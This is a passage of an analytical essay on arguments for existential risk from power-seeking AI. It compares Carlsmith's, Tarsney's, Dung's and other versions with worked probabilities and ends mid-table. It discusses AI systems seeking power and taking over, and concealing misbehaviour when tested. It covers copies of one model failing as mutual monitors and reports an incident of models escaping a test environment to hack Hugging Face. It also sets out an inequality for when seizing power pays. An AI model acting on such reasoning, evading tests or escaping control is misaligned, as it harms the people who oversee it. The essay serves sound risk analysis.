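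| Premise | If the tendency is strong | If the tendency is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Difficulty | 60% | 20% |
| High-Impact Failures | 80% | 20% |
| Disempowerment | 43% | 4% |

Her probability for Alignment Difficulty is the average of 60% and 20%, which is 40%. If that premise is true, a strong tendency is three times as likely as a weak one, because 60% is three times 20%. Her probability for High-Impact Failures is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. If that premise is also true, the probability of a strong tendency rises to about 92%, and the same calculation gives 40% for Disempowerment.

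These match Carlsmith's three figures, so if she agrees with him about the other premises, her total is also about 5%. It would rise to about 10% if she learned that the tendency was strong, and fall to less than 0.1% if she learned that it was weak. If she learned that it was weak and lowered only Alignment Difficulty, from 40% to 20%, she would get 2.6%, more than thirty times too high.

She could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose she doubts only whether AI systems with flawed objectives will seek power at all. If they will not, Alignment Difficulty is almost certainly false, so she should lower its probability. But High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment both assume that Alignment Difficulty is true, and if it is, her doubt no longer applies. Lowering them for the same reason would count the doubt three times. A doubt about how far the systems would go could still lower these later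 premises, because Alignment Difficulty could be true of systems that sought only a little extra power.

### The shorter version in *Essays on Longtermism*

Carlsmith later condensed the report into a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Thorstad co-edited. The chapter is less than half the length of the original (Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*). Its conclusion puts the risk at "greater than 10%", in line with his note of May 2022. The argument has the same structure. Thorstad, who takes his statement of it from the chapter, reports that Carlsmith still uses the 2070 date and makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones.

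The new figure implies more concern about power-seeking. If Carlsmith had become certain of both Timelines and Incentives and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to 9.9%. Unless he gave more weight to scenarios outside the six premises, he almost certainly raised at least one of Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. Fairly small increases would have been enough, since raising all three by a quarter, to 50%, 81% and 50%, gives 10%.

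In the chapter's conclusion, Carlsmith finds it "quite plausible" that it will be difficult to ensure that AI systems don't seek power over humans, and plausible that people will deploy them anyway and fail to contain the results. He does not predict that most systems will seek such power. The argument is easier to defend without that prediction, because people can be unable to rule out a danger even when it is fairly unlikely in any one system.

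The table gives Carlsmith's original credences and shows how each premise depends on the claim that AI systems will seek power.

| Premise | Credence | Dependence on the power-seeking claim |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | None directly, though the claim determines which kinds of system the premise covers. |
| Incentives | 80% | Slight, and in the opposite direction, because fear of power-seeking might discourage developers. |
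| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | Strong. Systems that look attractive to deploy must be liable to seek power in situations they would meet in use. |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | Strong. Deployed systems must seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. |
| Disempowerment | 40% | Strongest. The systems must seek enough power, and keep it firmly enough, for humanity to lose control permanently. |
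| Catastrophe | 95% | None once Disempowerment is assumed. It depends on what the systems would do with their power. |
| All six | about 5% | The claim affects the total mainly through Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. |

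## How other versions of the argument state the claim

Carlsmith spreads the power-seeking claim across three premises. Other authors give it a premise of its own, include it in their account of misalignment, or need only the claim that developers cannot rule it out. These choices determine how much a doubt about power-seeking weakens the argument, and where in the argument a reader should account for it.

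### A tendency that developers cannot rule out

Tarsney, who does not defend the argument as a whole, states it in three steps.

1. Agents with most possible final goals have a "default tendency" to seek power, provided they are good at choosing means to their ends.
2. It is hard for developers to be very confident, before they first release a new agent, that training has removed this tendency.
3. An agent that has superhuman abilities and values power as a means "would pose catastrophic risks to humanity".

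The default tendency is a separate premise, and it belongs to the pursuit reading because it concerns what agents will do. But it is a cautious form of that reading, since it describes agents whose goals nobody knows, and Tarsney doesn't argue that training will produce goals at random.

The claim about confidence relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals. It also relies on the premise that it is hard for developers to give an agent the goals they want, or at least to check before release that they have succeeded.

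The argument concludes that creating such agents is risky, which can be true even if catastrophe is unlikely. An engineer who thought a new dam had a one in fifty chance of bursting would refuse to approve it, although she would expect it to hold. Suppose that one agent in five would seek power dangerously if developers did nothing, that developers fail to remove this tendency a quarter of the time, and that a superhuman agent that keeps it causes a catastrophe four times in ten. The risk from releasing one such agent is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.02, or one in fifty, the same as the dam's.

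The weaker the tendency to seek power, the more likely the other two steps must be for the risk to stay at 2%. If only one agent in ten would seek power by default, developers would have to fail half the time. If only one in fifty would, developers would have to fail every time, and every failure would have to lead to catastrophe.

A weaker tendency to seek power also makes it easier for developers to be confident that an agent is safe. Consider a test that catches nine in ten power-seeking agents and never raises a false alarm. If half of all agents seek power by default, an agent that passes still has about a 9% chance of being power-seeking. If one in twenty does, the chance is about 0.5%. Anyone who relies on a modest tendency therefore needs good evidence that tests work badly. There is some reason to expect this, since, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower humanity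 would be unlikely to announce its plans. But Tarsney himself thinks it unclear whether reliable alignment will be difficult, and cites an argument that agents built on language models will be easier to align than those trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

All of this assumes that "modest" means uncommon. If it means that agents would seek only a little power, the claim about catastrophic harm fails instead. Tarsney lists several reasons why one might expect such harm. A superhuman agent would probably succeed in taking power from people, which might be catastrophic in itself. It might then pursue a ruinous goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips, or it might kill or enslave people to stop them from threatening its position. Each reason involves an agent willing to go to extremes. An agent that valued power only as an employee values a salary could satisfy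 the first two steps without doing any of these things.

Tarsney's third step therefore contains the catastrophic-pursuit reading, although it doesn't specify how far the agent would go. The step also depends on the agent being far ahead of its rivals. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world where none of them can hope for anything like absolute power, as is the case among people today.

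### A separate premise for seeking power

In 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung published a related five-premise argument for the bolder conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, they will build a misaligned system that has this capability and "tries to permanently disempower humanity".
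5. If such a system tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The fourth premise states the power-seeking claim separately and explicitly. It requires as high a degree of power-seeking as the catastrophic-pursuit reading. It requires fewer systems to seek power than Thorstad's version does, because a single system would make it true.

Dung calls a system "capable" of something if it would succeed if it tried, in the sense that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him. A system capable of disempowering humanity would therefore succeed if it tried, so the fifth premise is true almost by definition, apart from the date. A reader who thinks that people could defeat a hostile AI system should assign a lower probability to the first premise, whereas in Carlsmith's argument the same doubt mainly lowers the probability of Disempowerment.

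So if the fourth premise fails, no later step can make up for it. If misaligned systems would take some extra power but stop well short of controlling humanity, the argument fails. Dung defends the premise by arguing that a system optimising for a goal will try anything it believes it can achieve that would serve the goal and take comparatively little effort. Disempowering humanity would remove a source of interference and provide enormous resources, and a sufficiently capable system could do it with little effort.

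One objection is that people have similar reasons to want power, yet most do not try to rule the world. Dung replies that nobody today could do it, that some people plausibly would try if they could, and that the rest are held back by caring about others. He takes more seriously the possibility that AI systems will have messy motives, as people do, with many competing dispositions and no clear boundary between final and instrumental goals. Some people don't like being the centre of attention, and an AI system might have an equally incidental reason to avoid ruling anyone.

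Dung gives two answers to the objection that AI systems might have messy motives. The first is that messy motives would be hard to predict, which gives no strong reason to expect them to be friendly. The second is that current training methods may not produce them, because in reinforcement learning the reward appears to fix the system's final goal, and everything else the system learns is a means to that goal. The second answer fits poorly with his own case for misalignment, which relies partly on systems that learn a goal in training and fail to carry it into new situations. If training can instil a goal other than the one designers reward, it might also instil a mixture of goals, some of which would restrain the others. Dung concedes that systems may acquire tendencies that limit power-seeking.

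Dung points out that the third premise requires only one of many systems to be misaligned, which makes it easy to satisfy. This makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy, because it must then hold even if few systems are misaligned. If one in ten misaligned systems would attempt a takeover, and companies build only one misaligned system, the fourth premise has a probability of 10%. The fourth premise does not depend entirely on instrumental convergence, though, since Dung thinks somebody might deliberately release a system designed to take over.

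*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for the research group AI Impacts, also has a separate premise about power-seeking, but a much weaker one. Hadshar divides the argument into four claims. Preconditions covers when capable AI systems will arrive, and whether they will pursue goals consistently and understand their own situation. Misalignment is the claim that some of them will develop goals that conflict with human goals. Power-seeking is the claim that some capable, misaligned systems "will seek power in order to achieve their goals". Existential Consequences is the claim that this will disempower humanity and result in an existential catastrophe.

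This is the pursuit reading at low prevalence, with no minimum degree. A system that took a little computing time for a misaligned purpose would satisfy it. Hadshar's claim could therefore be true even if systems sought very little power. But the next claim, Existential Consequences, is about "this" power-seeking, and a few small thefts of computing time would not disempower anybody. That claim has to establish how far systems would go.

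An appendix matches these claims with Carlsmith's premises. Misalignment corresponds to Alignment Difficulty, Power-seeking to High-Impact Failures, and the two parts of Existential Consequences to Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Carlsmith's Incentives premise has no counterpart. Two of these matches are loose in ways that matter for the power-seeking claim. Carlsmith's Alignment Difficulty already concerns systems that would seek power, while Hadshar's Misalignment concerns only their goals. Carlsmith's High-Impact Failures also requires a trillion dollars of damage, but Hadshar's Power-seeking sets no threshold.

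This matters for anyone who moves probabilities between the two versions. Suppose a reader gives Misalignment 90% because she thinks at least one capable system will surely end up with a slightly wrong goal. If she then uses Carlsmith's 65% for the next step, she gets about 59% for both. Carlsmith's own figures for the corresponding premises, 40% and 65%, give 26%. To match his 26%, she would have to put the probability of high-impact power-seeking, given misaligned goals, at about 29%.

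Separating the claims lets Hadshar judge the evidence for each one instead of giving a single verdict on the danger from misaligned AI. In a 2023 review, Hadshar found strong empirical evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For power-seeking, Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments but no convincing real-world examples. Most of the six researchers interviewed for the review regarded the evidence for misaligned power-seeking as at least somewhat speculative, although all six worked on existential risk from AI.

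### Power-seeking inside another claim

The philosopher Adam Bales also wrote a chapter on the subject with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Thorstad quotes their statement of instrumental convergence, that goals such as survival and acquiring resources are "instrumentally useful for achieving almost any final goal". "Almost any" covers more goals than Bostrom's "wide range", but this is still only the usefulness reading of the claim.

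Thorstad lists Ngo and Bales's chapter among the works that defend catastrophic power-seeking by way of misalignment. He objects that this defence uses "misaligned" too broadly. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective", which covers both his tea-loving system and one that would exterminate people for computing power. A reader with the tea-loving system in mind might assign a 95% probability to the deployment of misaligned agents, and so end up accepting a conclusion about extermination.

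In this form of the argument, readers can easily miss how a weaker power-seeking claim weakens the conclusion, because the claim is not a separate premise whose probability they can lower. Replacing "almost any final goal" with "many final goals" would matter little if training tended to produce goals for which power is useful. But if misaligned systems wanted only a little power, misalignment would no longer be a good reason to expect disempowerment.

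*What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, an online version of a paper by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, defines misalignment in a way that avoids the problem. On its definition, a system is misaligned if its aligned goals don't carry over to new situations well enough to block the power-seeking that instrumental reasoning favors. The tea-loving system would count as safe if its other values were enough to stop it from seizing power. Misalignment is then harder to establish, and how much harder depends on the strength of the tendency toward power-seeking. If seizing power would bring a system only a small benefit, even a half-learned reluctance to harm people might outweigh it.

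Bales and colleagues organise their survey around why AI systems might seek power, why they might obtain it, why this could lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. Their overall claim is that under plausible assumptions "some AI systems will seek power, successfully obtain it and go awry". They attribute power-seeking to instrumental convergence, which "seems to suggest" that many AI systems will develop power-seeking subgoals. Their definition of instrumental convergence covers only usefulness, so this inference moves them to the pursuit reading.

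The survey states the strongest reading as a condition: if AI systems seek power "on large scales", conflict with humans might follow as the two sides compete for resources and influence. The survey gives little reason why catastrophe would result if systems seek power only on a small scale. This is less of a failing than it would be in Dung's argument, because the survey aims for plausibility, not proof or very high probability.

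A reader can also reject part of the survey's power-seeking claim and keep the rest. The survey describes the convergent subgoals as a mixed group that "need not stand or fall" together. Peter Salib, for instance, argues that an AI system might not want to improve itself, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. A reader who agrees with him can give up self-improvement and still expect systems to acquire resources. Doubting that systems would go to any trouble to acquire resources weakens the argument more, since competition over resources is one of the main ways the survey connects power-seeking to catastrophe.

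### What near-certainty requires

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their 2025 book the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is artificial superintelligence. The title is a conditional, so it leaves out Timelines and Incentives, but the remaining claim is far stronger than any of the other versions. "Anyone" rules out a careful developer building it safely, and "everyone dies" goes beyond disempowerment, because people could lose power and survive.

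The title does not mention seeking power, but one way to get from building a superintelligence to everybody's death has three steps: the system seeks power to an extreme degree, it succeeds, and the result kills everyone. For the conclusion to be 95% likely, the probabilities of the three steps would have to average about 98%. Practically every superintelligence that anyone might build would therefore have to seek power to an extreme degree, which is close to the strong claim that Thorstad thinks nobody has established.

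A reader who thinks extreme power-seeking is only 50% likely can't give extinction by this route more than a 50% chance. She would still think superintelligence extremely dangerous, and Tarsney's version of the argument would still easily hold. But she would no longer believe that everyone dies if anyone builds it, unless she expected most of the remaining cases to end in extinction for another reason.

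### Which version to use

The table compares the six versions. The last column describes what happens if AI systems turn out to be less inclined to seek power than the authors suppose.

| Version | Power-seeking claim | Reading | Place in the argument | If the tendency is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | Agents with most possible goals tend to seek power by default. | Pursuit; catastrophic pursuit enters with the harm. | Separate premise | Survives if few agents seek power; fails if they seek only a little. |
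| Dung | A misaligned system will try to disempower humanity. | Catastrophic pursuit by at least one system | Separate premise | Fails if no system would go that far. |
| *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | Some capable, misaligned systems will seek power. | Pursuit | Separate premise | The premise survives, but disempowerment becomes harder to defend. |
| Ngo and Bales | Power-related goals are useful for almost any final goal. | Usefulness | Inside misalignment | Misalignment no longer implies serious danger. |
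| Bales and colleagues | Power-related subgoals are useful for many goals, so many systems may adopt them. | Usefulness, then pursuit | Answer to one of four questions | The step to catastrophe weakens, though some subgoals may survive. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Any superintelligence would, in effect, seek power with fatal results. | Catastrophic pursuit, almost without exception | Implicit between building and extinction | Near-certainty goes, but a large risk may remain. |

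Tarsney's version is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a new and very capable agent, because her decision depends on how sure she can be that this agent is safe. She should add an explicit estimate of how far the agent would go, which his three steps leave implicit. Dung's argument is more useful for a dispute about whether AI systems would ever attempt a takeover, since opponents can reject his fourth premise without disputing the other four.

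Hadshar's headings are the easiest to use for sorting experiments and incidents, although evidence that systems seek power at all should not count as evidence that they would seek a great deal of it. The survey by Bales and colleagues is the best of these for a newcomer. Carlsmith's six premises remain the most practical choice for estimating an overall probability, because he gives a figure for each one and sets a threshold for damage before asking about disempowerment. A campaigner for strict regulation has little reason to adopt the near-certain version, because she already has a strong case if she can show that the risk is as high as one in fifty, and she doesn't have to defend a claim about every superintelligence that anybody could build.

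## Whether a rare tendency is enough when many systems are deployed

The High-Impact Failures premise is only about "some" deployed systems, so a reader who expects power-seeking to be rare can't reject it without considering how many systems people will deploy.

Let p be the probability that one system seeks power at some point while it is in use. Suppose for now that the systems are independent, so that the behaviour of one is no guide to the behaviour of the others. One system refrains with probability 1 − p, two systems both refrain with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n systems all refrain with probability (1 − p)^n. Either they all refrain or at least one does not, so:

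P(at least one seeks power) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 deployed systems independently has a 0.1% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At 0.01% each, that chance falls to about 10%.

| Chance that one system seeks power | 100 systems | 1,000 systems | 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
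| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Ten times as many systems make up for a tendency that is ten times rarer. If each of n systems has a small probability p of seeking power, whether that tendency is enough depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of power-seeking systems.

The 63% is close to the 65% that Carlsmith gives High-Impact Failures, but only by coincidence. His figure is for failures that cause a trillion dollars of damage, and he did not get it from this formula.

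Under the formula, decisions that each look cautious can also add up to a large risk. If fifty developers each release a system with a 1% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, although each developer sees only her own 1%. In practice some developers will take bigger risks than others. If forty-nine of them accept 0.1% and one accepts 20%, the chance that at least one system seeks power is about 24%, and the careless developer accounts for nearly all of it. Carlsmith suggests that developers who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, which would leave the least careful developers with the most powerful systems. But he adds that this may not happen, because responsible developers often have more money and talent.

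### Copies of one model share its dispositions

The independence assumption fails badly for copies of the same model. Suppose a manufacturer sells a thousand locks of one design, and there is a 5% chance that the design has a flaw. The chance that at least one customer owns a flawed lock is also 5%, but the formula with p = 5% and n = 1,000 would make a flawed lock practically certain.

Suppose five companies each build a family of models that share the same underlying training, and each family has a 5% chance of being disposed to seek power. If the families are independent, the chance that at least one has the trait is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. This chance stays the same however many copies the companies run, because models in the same family share the trait.

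There may never be many model families. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that only organisations with a lot of money can train the most capable models, so many AI agents will probably run on a few similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compared this kind of uniformity to farmers all planting the same crop. They showed mathematically that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is the most accurate choice for each of them.

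Even the five families may not be independent. Carlsmith notes that the difficulty of alignment could be a shared cause, since a problem that one company can't solve may be too hard for the rest. There is some evidence that models from different companies behave similarly in other ways. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 share-trading scenarios. After removing the part of each model's trading that responded to a gap between the share's price and its true value, they found that the remaining behaviour was correlated across models, and more strongly among the more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

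Ross and colleagues calculated that combining any number of such models could remove only about half of the variation in this remaining behaviour, because the models shared the other half. They studied only trading and leave open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Models do seem to share mistakes in other tasks, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification, many of which failed in the same way. These results concern shared errors, not shared goals, so they only weaken the case for treating model families as independent.

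Correlation between families can make it less likely that at least one has the trait but more likely that several do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard training method has a flaw nobody has noticed. If it does, each family has a 41% chance of the trait, and if it does not, each has a 1% chance. Each family's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the five has the trait is 14%, compared with 23% if the families were independent. The chance that three or more have it rises from about 0.1% to about 3.3%.

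### When a shared trait does appear

If a thousand deployed systems each have a 5% chance of having the trait, fifty will have it on average. If the systems are independent, the number will almost certainly fall between thirty and seventy. If they instead come from five independent families of two hundred copies each, and the copies in a family either all have the trait or all lack it, there is a 77% chance that none has it, a 20% chance that two hundred do, and a 2% chance that four hundred or more do.

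Two hundred systems that share a disposition could be much more dangerous than fifty unrelated ones. Carlsmith expects copies of a system may be able to share information and coordinate far better than groups of people can. The copies might also act alike without coordinating, because they would respond the same way to the same events.

Ross and colleagues observed something like this in a simulated market. When they replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of a language model, the price followed the share's true value more closely. They then showed every copy the same false commentary that the published value was 25–30% too high and that traders should use a lower one. When the market consisted entirely of these copies, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The experiment shows how one message can push a whole population the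 same way, but it is no evidence that the copies would seek power together, because they were following bad advice.

Shared dispositions also weaken supervision. A company might ask several AI systems to check each other's work, assuming that they will not all fail at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. If a model is disposed to seek power, asking another copy of it to watch for power-seeking may achieve little.

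Copies of a model with the trait will not necessarily cooperate, however. Two copies working for rival firms might each seek more computing power for their own employer's project, and the trait would then make them compete. They are most likely to cooperate if the trait gives them a shared goal that is met no matter which copy achieves it.

### How often a system meets temptation

Each copy also handles many inputs, and any of them could lead it to seek power. Suppose a model with the trait does so on one input in a million, and each copy handles 10,000 inputs. A single copy then has about a 1% chance of ever seeking power. A thousand copies handle ten million inputs between them, so at least one copy will almost certainly seek power.

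The number of copies therefore matters after all, but only if the model has the trait. Let q be the chance that the model has the trait, r the chance that a given input then leads to an attempt, and m the number of inputs that all its copies handle. If the inputs are independent:

P(at least one attempt) = q × (1 − (1 − r)^m)

If there is a 5% chance that a model has the trait (q), and a model with the trait shows it on one input in a million (r), the chance that the trait appears at least once is 3.2% after a million inputs and 5% after ten million. Further use cannot raise this chance above 5%, because there is a 95% chance that the model doesn't have the trait.

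Developers cannot observe most of these inputs in advance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that companies typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public may send it billions a day. They sampled many answers to each test query to measure how often it produced an unwanted behaviour. The rates for the riskiest queries followed a regular pattern as the number of queries grew, which let them forecast the risk in a much larger set.

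Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000. For misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemical instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also had some success in forecasting power-seeking choices. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who saw no failures in 900 queries and assumed there would be none in 90,000 could be wrong by much more.

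The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send. That is doubtful for the systems that matter most here. Carlsmith warns that a sophisticated system may notice when it is being tested and behave badly only in real use. Rare behaviour is hard to find even when a model conceals nothing. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a sampler to produce realistic examples of a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline that first samples from the original model until the behaviour appears. If the behaviour occurs once in a million answers, that baseline would need about a million attempts to find each example.

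### From an attempt to a trillion dollars of damage

An attempt to gain power may fail. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. He also imagines a system that has hacked into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them, which might be very hard to eradicate. The at-least-one formula does not distinguish between these two attempts.

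The trillion-dollar threshold applies to the total damage from all the systems, so if only a few seek power, each would have to do enormous harm. If p is 0.1% and companies deploy 10,000 independent systems, about ten will seek power, and they would have to do an average of $100 billion of damage each to reach the threshold. That is about five times the direct cost of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Carlsmith puts at about $20 billion. Ten ordinary office assistants could hardly do that much damage each, but ten systems that ran power stations or could copy themselves might. How much harm a system would risk doing depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

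Disempowerment depends even less on the formula. Carlsmith observes that a system can outperform the best individual workers without outperforming large organisations equipped with good technology. He thinks humanity's position would be "tenuous" if basically all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most economic and scientific growth. That scenario requires power-seeking to be very common among the most capable systems, so a rate of three in a thousand across unrelated systems would not produce it.

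A trait shared across the leading model families could bring about Disempowerment, even if such a trait is unlikely. A 5% chance that nearly all leading systems seek power therefore does more to support Disempowerment than near-certainty that 5% of them do, although at least one attempt is far more likely in the second case.

Competition between AI systems could help people in some cases. A system that expects a more capable rival to replace it may try to seize power before it is likely to succeed, and so reveal the danger. Systems with different objectives may also report or obstruct each other. But competition is not a reliable defence. The Spanish conquerors of Peru fought a civil war among themselves in the 1530s, but the Incas still lost their empire.

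Competition between systems is also less useful if they are alike. If the models varied, some attempts would probably come early, while other systems were still trustworthy enough to help. If nearly all the leading models had the same trait, people might see fewer early failures and have fewer reliable systems to turn to.

### Whether small failures bring correction

Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean power-seeking that people notice and correct in comparatively weak systems. Weak systems are worse at predicting when they will be caught, so they are more likely to misbehave where somebody can stop them. Fairly common power-seeking in weak systems might therefore be less dangerous than rare power-seeking in systems skilled enough to hide it.

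Ben Garfinkel, who also commented on Carlsmith's report, has argued that if AI improves gradually, people should notice this kind of problem long before it becomes catastrophic. As precedents for restraint, Carlsmith points out that societies have largely avoided human cloning and that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. He thinks frightening failures of AI systems could lead to bans that would otherwise be out of the question.

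Carlsmith still considers it too optimistic to rely on warnings, partly because people can recognise a problem without solving it. If trainers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. As systems become better at predicting what people will notice, visible failures may become rarer while the underlying problem remains, and developers may wrongly conclude that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence. Safer systems may also cost more or perform worse, putting careful developers at a disadvantage. Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change, which governments have yet to solve although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause.

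*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an online essay that advocates an immediate halt to work on more capable AI, lists conditions an event must meet to prompt an effective response. Among other things, it must be sudden and unexpected, and people must blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development instead of more. Covid-19 killed at least 15 million people, by the essay's figures, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. An attack using AI might even increase spending on AI for defence.

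Many small failures are especially unlikely to meet these conditions, because people get used to them. A trillion dollars of damage spread evenly over ten years would be $100 billion a year, less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Such losses could satisfy High-Impact Failures without causing the shock that a single trillion-dollar disaster would.

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how institutions respond. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recounts that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years and that others had often dismissed the predictions as alarmist. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, also called the incident a warning shot. It quoted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,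 who fears that the public sees only "the tip of the iceberg" because companies can keep quiet about incidents that harm nobody outside the company.

Existing rules may not force companies to report such incidents. LawAI, a legal research group, examined a list of four kinds of reportable incident and concluded that three did not cover the Hugging Face breach and the fourth might not either. Nvidia responded to the breach by launching an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, but also a sign that the incident had spurred the industry to act. A visible failure can prompt action, but that action may serve the people taking it more than it reduces the danger.

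The timing of these responses affects the probabilities a reader should assign. The probability of Disempowerment is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage, which means that earlier warnings did not prevent it. Suppose a reader thinks society is equally likely to respond to warnings well or badly, and that the chance of a trillion-dollar failure is 40% if it responds well and 90% if it responds badly. Her probability for High-Impact Failures is the average, 65%. If the failure then happens, her probability that society responds badly should rise from 50% to about 69%.

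Her hope that people will learn from small failures therefore belongs mainly in High-Impact Failures. If she counts it again at full strength in Disempowerment, her total will be too low. She can still allow for the possibility that a trillion-dollar disaster would make people act even if smaller ones had not.

### Mistakes to look for

The number of times deployed copies of a model try to seize power depends on how often they meet situations that prompt an attempt, as well as on the rate measured in the laboratory. Suppose researchers put a model in a contrived situation 500 times, and it tries to seize control of a computer in ten of them. Every copy has the same disposition, which leads to an attempt about 2% of the time in that situation. The result does not mean that 2% of copies are power-seekers, or that a million copies will include 20,000 of them. A million copies that each meet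 the situation daily may make 20,000 attempts a day, but if no copy is ever put in a similar situation, the test gives no reason to expect any attempts.

Conversely, a test that finds no power-seeking does not prove that the rate is zero. A model that seeks power on 0.3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of making no attempts in a thousand independent trials. It would then probably make several attempts in its next thousand inputs.

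Another mistake is to use n × p as a probability. A tendency of 0.1% among 10,000 systems gives an expected number of ten, which cannot be a probability. The formula also assumes that all n systems stay in use. If the developer withdraws the model because of the first attempt, correction comes too late to prevent that attempt but may prevent hundreds more.

People also combine probabilities from different premises without checking what each one assumes. Someone might calculate a 95% chance that at least one of a thousand systems seeks power, use that as the probability of High-Impact Failures, and then multiply by Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment. But his 40% assumes that a trillion dollars of damage has already occurred. The calculation shows only that about three systems are likely to seek power, and the chance that three attempts of unknown size end in permanent human disempowerment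 could be far lower than 40%.

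## How far a system would go, given what it could gain and lose

How often deployed systems seek power, and how much they seek, depends on what they expect to gain and lose. Carlsmith came to think his 2021 report dealt with this poorly, and in the comments under a later essay he called its discussion of instrumental convergence "one of the weakest parts". He had argued in the report that a system which misbehaves on some inputs will probably seek power on some inputs. He still finds that reasonable, but predicting what a system will do on the inputs it actually receives requires considering its objectives, abilities and circumstances together.

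Carlsmith revised his 2024 *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* The essay sorts the conditions for dangerous power-seeking into three groups, which concern a system's agency, motivation and incentives.

### What must be in place before a system tries

The agency conditions require that the system can make plans, that a plan drives its behaviour in the case at hand, and that it sticks to the plan. A language model might write a good business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects, which would meet the first condition but not the second. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then stays at home fails the third.

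Finally, the system must consider a plan that involves seizing power, which Carlsmith's imagined grid system never does. A system that overlooks such a plan might have rejected it anyway, as someone fetching a coffee would reject taking over the world to make sure of getting it. Or it might have pursued the plan, like a sociopath who has never thought of robbing his elderly neighbour but would do it if the idea occurred to him. Relying on the second kind of oversight is riskier, because safety then depends on a very capable system repeatedly missing something it would want to do.

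To have a motive to seek power, a system must care at least partly about outcomes in the world, and over a period long enough to gain power and use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, stolen computing power may arrive too late to help.

Carlsmith expects future systems to meet most of these conditions, since planning is useful, but he is less sure how far into the future their goals will extend. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build a system that cares about the unlimited future, although customers will want some projects that last for years. A system could also acquire long-term concerns by accident, for example if it learned to avoid harm and took this to include harm in the distant future.

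### When an attempt is worth making

The incentive conditions compare the system's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to abandon her normal life and go on the run. If she fails, the police may catch her. If she does nothing, she keeps her job.

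Her choice depends on how much she wants $10 million in those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, how happy she is at work, and how likely she is to succeed. Carlsmith presents these factors in a diagram. As an inequality, the attempt is worth making if:

p × (S − I) + (1 − p) × F > C

Here p is the agent's estimate of the chance of success, S is the value of success, I is the agent's aversion to the means of achieving it, F is the value of failure, and C is the value of cooperating, which for the employee means going on with her job.

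Suppose an employee has no qualms about stealing, and that a successful theft is worth 1 to her, a failed one 0 and keeping her job 0.6. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is then worth p to her, so she should make it only if p is above 60%. She would not try at 50%, but she would if her job were worth only 0.4 to her.

The table changes one value at a time from this starting case.

| Change | Chance of success needed |
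|---|---|
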